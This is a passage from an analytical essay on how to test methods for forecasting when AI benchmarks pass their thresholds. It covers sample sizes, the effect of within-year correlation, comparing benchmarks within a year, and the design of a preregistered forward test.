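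The true frequency may not match either forecast. The 15% forecast has the better expected log score if the true frequency is above 6.6%, so a test has to show that the frequency is above that threshold. If the true frequency is 15%, this takes about 110 independent cases, at the same 2.5% risk of a false result and 80% chance of a correct one. If it is 10%, the 15% forecast is still better on average, but showing this takes about 500 cases.

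This limit has affected real collections of questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts were biased towards faster progress. Those questions covered many subjects besides sudden falls, so they probably provided much less information about falls than 64 questions specifically about falls would.

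Common shocks make independent cases expensive. Suppose a test follows 20 benchmarks each year, and the outcomes within a year have a correlation $\rho$:

| Correlation within a year | Independent cases per year | Years to reach 30 cases | Years to reach 110 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 9 | 32 |

At the highest of these correlations, following more benchmarks each year would barely help. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, which largely determines whether a useful test would take three years or a generation.

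We can learn faster how well a forecasting method works by testing whether it predicts which benchmarks will fall instead of how many. A new AI technique that raises every benchmark's chance of falling in a given year affects the total, but has much less effect on how benchmarks compare within that year. A forecasting method that gives 30% to the benchmarks that fall and 5% to those that don't would do well on this test whether many fall that year or few. The pooled hazard could not do well, because it gives every benchmark in the same year the same probability.

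### A forward test

A forward test would record the forecasts before anyone knew the answers, as Sempere did with mathematical conjectures. The organisers would first write down which benchmarks qualify, such as those published in the past two years with a best score below 50%, and then draw 20 of them at random. Random selection would bring in the obscure tests that lists of famous benchmarks leave out, where high forecasts score worst.

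For each benchmark, the organisers would publish the threshold, the version of the questions, the software around the model, the number of attempts per question and the spending limit. Costa asks for most of these details in any dated forecast, along with a backtest whose rules are fixed in advance. An independent group would then run each major new model on the same setup. If the benchmark's owner corrected the questions, the group would run several models on both versions to separate the effect of the corrections from changes in the models. A separate forecasting question would cover the best score under any setup, because developers will find better setups.

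Every January, each method would give a probability that each benchmark passes its threshold by December. The code for the trend, the hazard and the jump model would be public, so nobody could adjust a parameter after a surprising result. Human forecasters could answer the same questions. The organisers would fix the lowest permitted probability in advance, because lowering it from 1% to one in a billion would have raised the trend's average log score in the test above from 1.92 to about 8.4. They would keep scoring benchmarks their owners had abandoned, and would estimate uncertainty by treating each year, not each benchmark, as one observation.

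The test should also record large rises that stop short of the threshold. A rise from 2% to 24% is 2.7 in log-odds, and although it falls short of an 85% threshold, forecasters can use it to help estimate how often jumps come and how large they are. Such rises are likely to be more common than falls, so the jump model's two unknown numbers could become clear years before there are enough falls to compare the four methods.
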